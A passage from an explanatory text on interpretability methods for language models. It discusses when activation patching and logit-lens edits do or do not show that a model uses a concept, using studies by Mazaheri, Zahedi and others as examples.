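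That interpretation is right, but the late figure is less informative than it looks. A state replaced near the top of the network can barely affect other tokens, so the measured prediction must have come from the patched position. At the last layer, that prediction depends only on the patched state, so a complete replacement has to reproduce the source sentence's prediction. The middle-layer result is more interesting because the model could still attend to the original context. It is also unclear how some of the sentence pairs could work. In "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the state at "bank" is identical because the words that differ come later, so swapping it changes nothing.

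The study used cosine distances without correcting for how similar unrelated states are, and it didn't test whether a trained decoder could separate the meanings. It therefore shows a weakness of cosine distance as a readout, not that the meanings could no longer be decoded.

### What a failed patch leaves open

A patch may fail only because it was made too early or too late. In Mazaheri's experiment, a donor language inserted at layer 33 had disappeared from the readout by layers 46 to 51. About half the effect survived when the patch was made at layer 36, and nearly all of it at layer 39. Later layers may have recomputed the original language from the passage, although Mazaheri didn't test this directly and notes that they could also have overwritten the inserted information. Wang and Reid found signs of a similar recovery in models that run their layers several times. After a patch in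 one pass, later passes partly restored the original answer from the context.

Redundant copies can have a similar effect. The doctor passage mentions the remapped word twice, and the question mentions it again, so if only one of these states changes, the others may still lead the model to the forest. Replacing more states can help. When Mazaheri patched only the final token, the predicted letter's margin rose, but the edit was too small to make the model choose that letter reliably more often. Patching the last twelve tokens increased the predicted letter's share by 34 points relative to the unrelated letters.

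The effect also depends on which activations are replaced. Replacing all 14 attention and feed-forward outputs from layers 36 to 42 had no reliable effect on the answer, while replacing the hidden state at layer 42 raised the predicted letter's share by 43 points relative to the unrelated letters. This doesn't show that the attention and feed-forward components contribute nothing, because their donor-run outputs are added to a state that still contains information from the original run, and later layers may not be able to use the combination.

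Some failures occur because the model cannot do the task even without a patch. Llama-3.1-8B gave the right letter only 61% of the time before any patch, and Mazaheri found no layer at which its patched answers could be interpreted. For the doctor passage, a researcher should start with questions the model answers correctly under both meanings. They should then try several layers and positions, include an edit known to work, and report both the change in the answer margin and the number of changed answers.

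The choice of donors can also change the conclusions. Mazaheri repeated an object-tracking experiment with four different assignments of donors. Under each assignment, between 15 and 23 of the 42 components tested had statistically significant effects, but only 14 had them under all four.

### What a successful patch leaves open

The easiest way to make a patch succeed is to directly raise the probability of the expected word. In the country task, Zahedi and colleagues added the logit-lens direction for a different capital to the state at the last token. From layer 7 onwards, this made the new capital the most probable answer for at least 90% of the items. The edit changed the model's answer without changing which country it represented internally.

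If a researcher inserts the direction for "river" at "doctor" and then asks what "doctor" refers to, the answer "river" could have the same cause. The boat and fire questions are better tests because their answers are "yes" and "no". A strong river direction could still influence the answer through general associations with boats, so the researcher should also insert it at an unrelated word in the passage.

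Adding a new concept and removing the old one also test different things. In the doctor passage, adding the river can show that the model is able to use a river concept at that point. Removing the forest tests more directly whether the model was using the forest before the edit. Gong and colleagues tested Concept Lens with three versions of the swap: one that did both, one that only added the new concept and one that only removed the old one. They set the size of the addition from the partner prompt instead of adjusting it until the answer changed.

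Patching the whole state also doesn't show whether the part that changes the answer is the part the lens reads. Mazaheri tested this by removing the lens direction for the donor's language from the inserted state at layer 39. The rate of the predicted letter fell by 11 to 19 percentage points, or roughly a third to nearly half. Removing a random direction, which changed the state by the same amount, had almost no effect. This is the best evidence in these studies that a readable concept drives an answer. But at least half of the effect remained, so the answer also depended on information outside that direction.

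A successful edit may work by creating a state that the model would never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that, for three common kinds of intervention, edited states differed from natural ones more than natural states differed from each other, even with methods known to change behaviour accurately. An edit that inserts the concept of a forest can therefore show how the model responds to the edited state, but not whether the original passage produced a similar one.
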